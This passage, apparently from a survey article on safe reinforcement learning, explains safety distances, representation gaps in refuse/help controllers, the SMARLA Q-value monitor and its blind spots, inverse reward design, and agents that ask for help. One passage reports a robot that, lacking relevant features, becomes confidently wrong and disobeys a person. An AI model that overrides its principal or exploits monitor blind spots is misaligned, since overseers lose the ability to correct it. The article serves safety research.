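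| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 5,311 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 10,170 | 8,682 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 2,966 | 2,889 |

Average task performance also rose in all eight comparisons. With CPO, for example, the success rate in the driving task rose from 9% to 47%. The improvement in driving cost with CRPO is much smaller than the variation between training runs, but the overall pattern is convincing. In a navigation task with camera images, Mani and colleagues found that the distances more than tripled the average return and reduced the rate of violations by 15%.

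The learned distances also helped in a new task, but less than distances learned from scratch on that task, because the two tasks had different hazards. Further training on the new task removed most of this disadvantage.

The method can miss a danger that is many steps away. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The method treats the entrance as safe because the end is far away, even though an agent that enters cannot get out. The cart's choice between two ramps has the same structure, and if the ramp were long enough, the method would miss the people at the bottom. The method also does not distinguish degrees of harm, so it treats scraping a shelf the same as hitting a person.

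### Does the representation keep enough for a safe choice?

When a controller that uses learned features makes an unsafe choice, it may have used the features badly, or the features may have lacked information it needed. Training the controller better can fix only the first problem. Li and Shen (2026) separate these causes in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* by comparing the best possible controller given only the features with the best possible controller given the full state. They call the difference in average loss the information gap.

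The researchers tested this on controllers that decide whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. In one experiment with SmolLM2, the controller received the text of the policy it had to apply and two yes/no features from the model's internal activity. Human raters scored the responses, and the researchers converted the scores to a loss between 0 and 1.

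On 96 test cases from new policy areas, the information gap was 0.117 for one set of features and 0.108 for another. On an earlier sample of 80 cases, which included areas used to select the features, both gaps were about 0.035. Better training could not have closed these gaps for any controller with the same inputs.

One pair of requests shows how this happens. A request involving an accessible meeting and a referral deserved help, while the other asked for fabricated documents. Both had the same policy text and the same two feature values, so the controller had to treat them alike:

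| Request | Loss if it asks | Loss if it refuses | Loss if it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

The best single choice is to refuse both, which gives an average loss of 0.3125. With the full state, the controller could help with one and refuse the other, reducing the average loss to 0.05. Li and Shen picked this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are. The two features are also a very small part of the model's internal activity, and many of the gaps disappeared in the tested cases when the controller received more features.

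Checking states in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose asking and helping are tied for best in one state, asking and refusing in another, and refusing and helping in a third. Any two of these states share a best choice, but no choice is best in all three. Li and Shen constructed such an example, but the natural-language candidate they found did not hold up in further tests.

An average gap can hide a rare but serious mistake, so Li and Shen also calculate the largest unavoidable shortfall within each group of merged states. This number doesn't depend on how common the states are, which makes it more useful than the average for a feature like C, provided the test cases include a person.

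### Predicting violations from Q-values

A monitor watches an agent without choosing its actions, and raises an alarm early enough for another system to intervene. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that needs only the agent's Q-values, so it works without access to the agent's network or training data.

SMARLA divides the range of Q-values into intervals of width d. If two states have Q-values in the same interval for every action, it treats them as one abstract state. In a highway driving task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136. A second program learns from labeled test runs which abstract states tend to occur in runs that end in a violation. During a new run, this program estimates the probability of a violation from the abstract states visited so far, and raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

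Over 1,000 runs of each task, the results were:

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 99 of 99 | 11 |
| Driving up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 |

On average, SMARLA raised the alarm with more than 70% of the run remaining in the first two tasks and about 45% remaining in the highway task. It did very well on the two simple tasks, but on the highway it missed 19 collisions and raised more false alarms than correct ones.

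All three tasks suit the method in a way many real tasks would not, because a violation also reduces the agent's reward. Highway collisions and boundary crossings in the hill task bring penalties. In the pole task, a violation ends the run, so the agent stops earning reward. Dangerous states therefore tend to have different Q-values from safe ones.

At the cart's junction, the Q-values are the same whichever aisle is occupied. SMARLA would assign both situations to one abstract state, and no amount of correctly labeled data could teach it to distinguish them by that state. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify merging such states on the grounds that the agent perceives them as identical. That is reasonable for predicting what the agent will do, but it means the monitor can miss the same differences the agent misses.

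Including a penalty in the reward helps only partly, because the fast aisle with a 5% risk and the slow, empty one would still have equal Q-values. Wide intervals can also hide risks. With d at 5, the setting for the hill task, and a penalty of 100, collision risks a few percentage points apart can fall in the same interval.

In use, an agent may also reach an abstract state that never occurred in the monitor's training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when this happens, but chose to ignore the new state and rely on the familiar ones because new states were rare in their tests. When a cart meets a person for the first time, an unfamiliar set of Q-values might be the only warning, and SMARLA would discard it. A monitor could do better if it received the person sensor's reading or a separate estimate of cost in addition to the agent's Q-values.

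### Someone has to name the hazard

All of these methods need a person to define harm in advance, as a cost, a label, a rule or a score. Most also need examples of harm. Ji and Filieri's agent has to visit an unsafe state, Mani and colleagues' network learns from attempts that ended badly, and SMARLA needs recorded violations.

A written rule can avoid this second requirement, because an engineer can forbid the cart to move while C is 1 even if the data contain no record of a person in the guarded area. If the engineer thinks of the person sensor before the door opens, a simple shield is therefore the best of these options for the locked warehouse, and it takes little work to build. The rule would not protect against a hazard that nobody had listed, such as a liquid spill that makes the brakes useless.

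The system also has to recognize the hazard when it occurs. In Tempe, a shield that made Uber's car brake for pedestrians would not have responded to the woman crossing the road, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

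## Acting cautiously when a feature's importance is unknown

Developers can try to guard against hazards that nobody has listed by making a system cautious about any feature whose importance its training did not establish. The system then needs a way to identify those features and a safe action to take when it encounters one.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Engineers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may be wrong for others. For this reason, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than as the definition of it. The paper assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment. A designer who never saw anyone in the guarded area could easily leave out a penalty for driving at people, so the missing penalty is little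 evidence that the designer would accept such driving.

The method considers many candidates for the reward that the designer really had in mind. For each one, it calculates how likely the designer would have been to write the reward that the robot received. If each reward is a list of weights, the probability of a candidate w after the designer has written w̃ is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

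Here φ̃ lists how often each rewarded or penalized event happens in training when the robot follows w̃, so w·φ̃ is the candidate's score for that behavior. P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose the cart's designer had two rewards to choose from. Both give 10 for a delivery and subtract 1 for waiting, but only one includes the penalty of 100 for moving while C holds. The designer chose the one without it. Before the designer chose, both rewards were equally likely to be the intended one. The value of β is 0.1.

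In the locked warehouse, the cart behaves the same way and scores 10 under either reward. A designer who wanted the penalty would therefore have been just as likely to omit it as a designer who didn't want it, so the probability that the penalty belongs in the reward stays at 50%.

Now suppose a person was in the area during training, when the cart was one step from its drop-off point. If the designer wanted the penalty, omitting it would have led to a score of −90 instead of 8, so the chance of omitting it is

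e^(−9) / (e^(−9) + e^0.8) ≈ 0.00006

If people made no difference, the chance would be about 0.55. The probability that the penalty belongs in the reward falls from 50% to about 0.01%. The missing term is strong evidence after one kind of training but no evidence after the other.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, they use a random sample of rewards. In the other, they proceed as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behavior that the written reward produces in training, and infer the intended reward from those.

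### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot that knows a weight is uncertain may still act dangerously if it maximizes its average reward. If the penalty has a 1% chance of belonging in the reward, going has an average reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9 and waiting has a reward of 8, so the cart drives at the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot draws a sample of plausible rewards and picks the path with the highest worst-case score across them. The robot can account for a penalty only if the sample includes it. If each draw has a 1% chance of including the penalty, a sample of 100 rewards has a 37% chance of missing it.

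In tests, taking the worst sampled reward separately at each step was much safer than taking it once for the whole path. At separate steps, different sampled rewards can penalize different dangers, whereas for a whole path a single sampled reward would have to penalize them all.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. If the planner sets one option's value to zero under every candidate reward, that option looks risk-free, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under all of those rewards. With the starting position as the reference, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In these tests, typical behavior from training worked best as the reference, probably because the robot could usually find a path similar to the ones in training.

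### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid with a target and three kinds of ground: dirt, grass and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and never enter lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps contained 5% lava, and the researchers measured how often the robot entered it.

In the simplest version, the robot has an input for each terrain, including lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through the lava, because the reward's weight on lava was never tested in training. The robot using inverse reward design and risk-averse planning avoided the lava.

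In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training, so it would have behaved the same there however the reward was divided between them. In the tests, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally heads for the lava if that reward relies on the wrong sensor. With inverse reward design, the robot remains uncertain about the division, so it prefers a target that both sensors recognize, and it went to the lava less often. By the same reasoning, the cart with a main and a backup person sensor would favor waiting if either one reports a person.

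The last two versions are more realistic, because the designer has forgotten that lava exists and the robot has no input for it. The robot instead receives 50 noisy numbers from each square, whose typical values depend on the terrain. When the reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, the results were close to those of the simpler versions.

All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on that label. The classifier had no label for lava and often labeled at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design still used the raw numbers as input, and the inference was harder because no simple weighted sum of those numbers reproduces the classifier's decisions.

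These experiments show that the idea works in small grids with simple rewards. It can't work if the true reward, or something close to it, isn't among the candidates. For example, if the inputs described terrain by its color, there might be no weighted sum of red, green and blue that penalizes only lava.

### Mud that no demonstration contained

Robots that infer a reward from human demonstrations can have the same gap. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) had a person steer a simulated robot through a mud-free part of a village, almost always on asphalt. A standard method gave grass a weight of −0.304 but left the weight of mud at 0, just as training in the locked warehouse left the weight on C unchanged. As a result, the robot preferred mud to grass.

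Their own method allows each terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1 and calculates how probable each combination is, given the demonstrations. If the weight of a terrain is uncertain enough, the method assigns the lowest value, −2. Otherwise it assigns the average. One version starts with almost all combinations equally likely, while an "informed" version starts with some knowledge of which terrains are preferable. These are averages over five runs on each of three routes:

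| Method | Time in mud on each route | Path length on each route |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| New, uninformed | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| New, informed | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

On the second route, avoiding the mud made the path over 60% longer. On the other two routes, the informed version's paths were not significantly longer than the standard method's.

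The improvement is large, but the rule for uncertain terrains didn't produce it. Mud never counted as uncertain under the threshold that Ellis and colleagues chose, so it got an average weight of −0.687 in one version and −1.253 in the other. The four allowed weights average −0.5 before any demonstrations, and asphalt got the maximum of 1. The robot therefore avoided mud mostly because an untested terrain starts with a lower weight than a good terrain has.

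A stricter threshold would have made the rule apply in the uninformed version, but the rule would also have given grass −2. The robot would then have treated terrain the driver merely disliked the same as terrain nobody had tested.

### Asking the designer

The designer can often answer questions that the training data left open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a program that has the designer compare several possible rewards and choose the one that leads to the best behavior in the training environment. The program picks the comparisons likely to be most informative, but they can't reveal anything about a feature that the training environment lacks.

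*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) proposes collecting environments that the robot meets in use and asking about them in batches. In one experiment on small grids, each new batch contained features absent from all the earlier ones. The program needed about 40 answers to reach optimal behavior, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Another program that knew the true reward supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer.

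Until someone has answered a question about a new feature, the robot depends on cautious planning. The planner that did best in Liampas's comparison subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. When the robot was very uncertain, this planner roughly halved the variance compared with one that ignored risk, but the robot also earned much less reward. In one example, the robot stayed close to its starting point, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

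Penalizing variance can even lead a robot to choose a certain harm. Suppose one option always loses 5 points, and another gains 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 25 = −20, while the first scores −5. The robot therefore picks the certain loss, even though the second option's worst result, 0, is better. A worst-case planner would choose the second option.

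### Asking an expert in unfamiliar situations

A system can also ask for help while it is working, but it has to know when to ask. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Their agent could ask for help at any step, and a second agent, trained with coins in random places, then chose the move.

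With five of the methods, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which move to make. With each of these, it got the coin more often than an agent without help. But it rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, and asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

The researchers then tried a detector of unfamiliar inputs called Deep SVDD, which fits the smallest sphere around its internal representation of the training data and scores each new input by its distance from the center. It barely beat the uncertainty methods when applied to the screen image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal features, but no better than asking for help at random moments. Random requests also beat all five uncertainty methods, probably because more of them came early, when help was still useful.

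To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Developers couldn't do this in practice, but the comparison shows what each kind of input makes possible. The program that received the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The program that received the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges.

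This suggests that the agent's internal features didn't represent the coin, which fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made no difference to a CoinRun critic's estimates. The evidence is indirect, since asking near ledges also worked well. But if this interpretation is right, training removed the information that the alarm needed. A detector for the cart should therefore receive the person sensor's reading directly, rather than through the network that may have learned to ignore it.

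The same researchers later ran a much larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). It tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert, including detectors of unfamiliar inputs, in 19 simulated environments. The agents had no access to the expert during training. Each step under the expert's control carried a penalty, set as a fraction of the average reward per step, and at the largest penalty an agent that always asked for help ended up with almost no reward. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible.

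*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) addresses robots that explore difficult terrain supervised by a remote operator. It notes that badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving performance, and proposes using recorded data to learn when a request for help is likely to be useful. This could work well for common problems such as getting stuck, but if a hazard never occurred in the recordings, they contain no example of a request that helped with it.

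Theoretical guarantees for systems that ask for help also depend on which features those systems have. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that never observes its rewards and can learn only from a mentor. It assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. The assumption fails if someone has deleted C from the cart's inputs, because an empty area and an occupied one then have identical descriptions, and copying "go" from the first to the second loses 98 points.

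### Abstaining when the choice is close

Most state abstractions record which action is best but not the decision margin, meaning how much better that action is than the others. In a position paper, Tanwisuth and Leja propose recording the margin too and having the system abstain when it is small.

An abstraction that records margins would fix one problem with merging states that share the same best action and value. In the earlier example of the wet floor and the person in the area, the margins are 1 and 98, so the abstraction would keep the two states separate.

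But margins can be small in safe situations and look normal in dangerous ones. With an empty area and a clear path, going is worth 10 and waiting 8, a margin of only 2. If the cart learned its Q-values in the locked warehouse and ignores C, it calculates the same margin of 2 when a person walks in. No threshold can then separate the two cases, because the margin is based only on what the cart has learned, which includes nothing about people.

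The paper is a proposal without experiments. Tanwisuth and Leja list open problems, including how to set the threshold when people disagree about how bad it is to make an error or to abstain.

### The feature has to stay visible

For yes/no inputs, the simplest detector takes only a few lines of code. It lists the values each input took in training and raises an alarm when an input takes a new value. In the locked warehouse, this would detect the first person to enter the area. Many engineers already run a zero-variance filter before training, which finds the right inputs to watch but deletes them.

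If A and C always matched in training, each value of C appeared there, and only the combination "clear path, person in the area" is new. A detector can check pairs of inputs for new combinations, though 100 inputs make 4,950 pairs. If people were rare in training or the reward ignored them, the detector won't flag anything, because C = 1 already appeared in training.

Inverse reward design can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a feature that varied. In the earlier example of people walking behind a barrier, the designer might write no penalty for moving while C holds, and the method would infer that none is needed. If the cart has no input for the barrier, its planner will still treat moving as safe after someone removes the barrier.

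In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes a related result. In a simulated game, a person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot could obey or follow its own estimate of what the person wanted. Irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out. When relevant features were missing, the robot could become "confidently wrong" and might disobey from the first round. Hadfield-Menell concludes that when designers doubt they have identified the relevant features, the robot should defer to people, at least for a long initial period.

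### Stopping can be dangerous, and alarms can be false

Deferring assumes that there is time to ask and a safe way to wait. Hadfield-Menell gives the self-driving car as an exception, since a passenger who suddenly has to take over may drive worse than the car would by following its own best guess. Stopping also doesn't make a cart safer when it is in the path of a moving forklift. The choice of reference point in risk-averse planning therefore matters, because a planner that treats standing still as risk-free will treat it as safe even in the forklift's path. An engineer can include the danger of stopping among the possible rewards only if they anticipate it.

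False alarms are a problem even where stopping is safe. With the earlier rewards, the cart should wait only if the chance that a person is present is at least 2%, so stopping for alarms is worthwhile only if at least one in 50 is real.

Suppose a person appears once in 10,000 situations, and each harmless aspect of the warehouse, such as the color of a new pallet, is unfamiliar in 0.1% of them. If the detector monitors five such aspects, it raises about 50 false alarms for each real one, which is already the limit. If it monitors 200, it raises about 1,800. A larger penalty for hitting people would justify more stops, but a warehouse may switch off a cart that stops in 18% of situations.

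The best reply is to have the system ask about each kind of novelty only once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, partly because a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Once someone confirms that a new pallet color is harmless, the cart no longer needs to stop for it. The number of questions then depends on how many kinds of novelty there are, not on how often each appears.

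Giving those answers takes people's time, and the cart will also act on wrong answers, as the Waymo car in Austin did after a remote worker made a mistake about a school bus.
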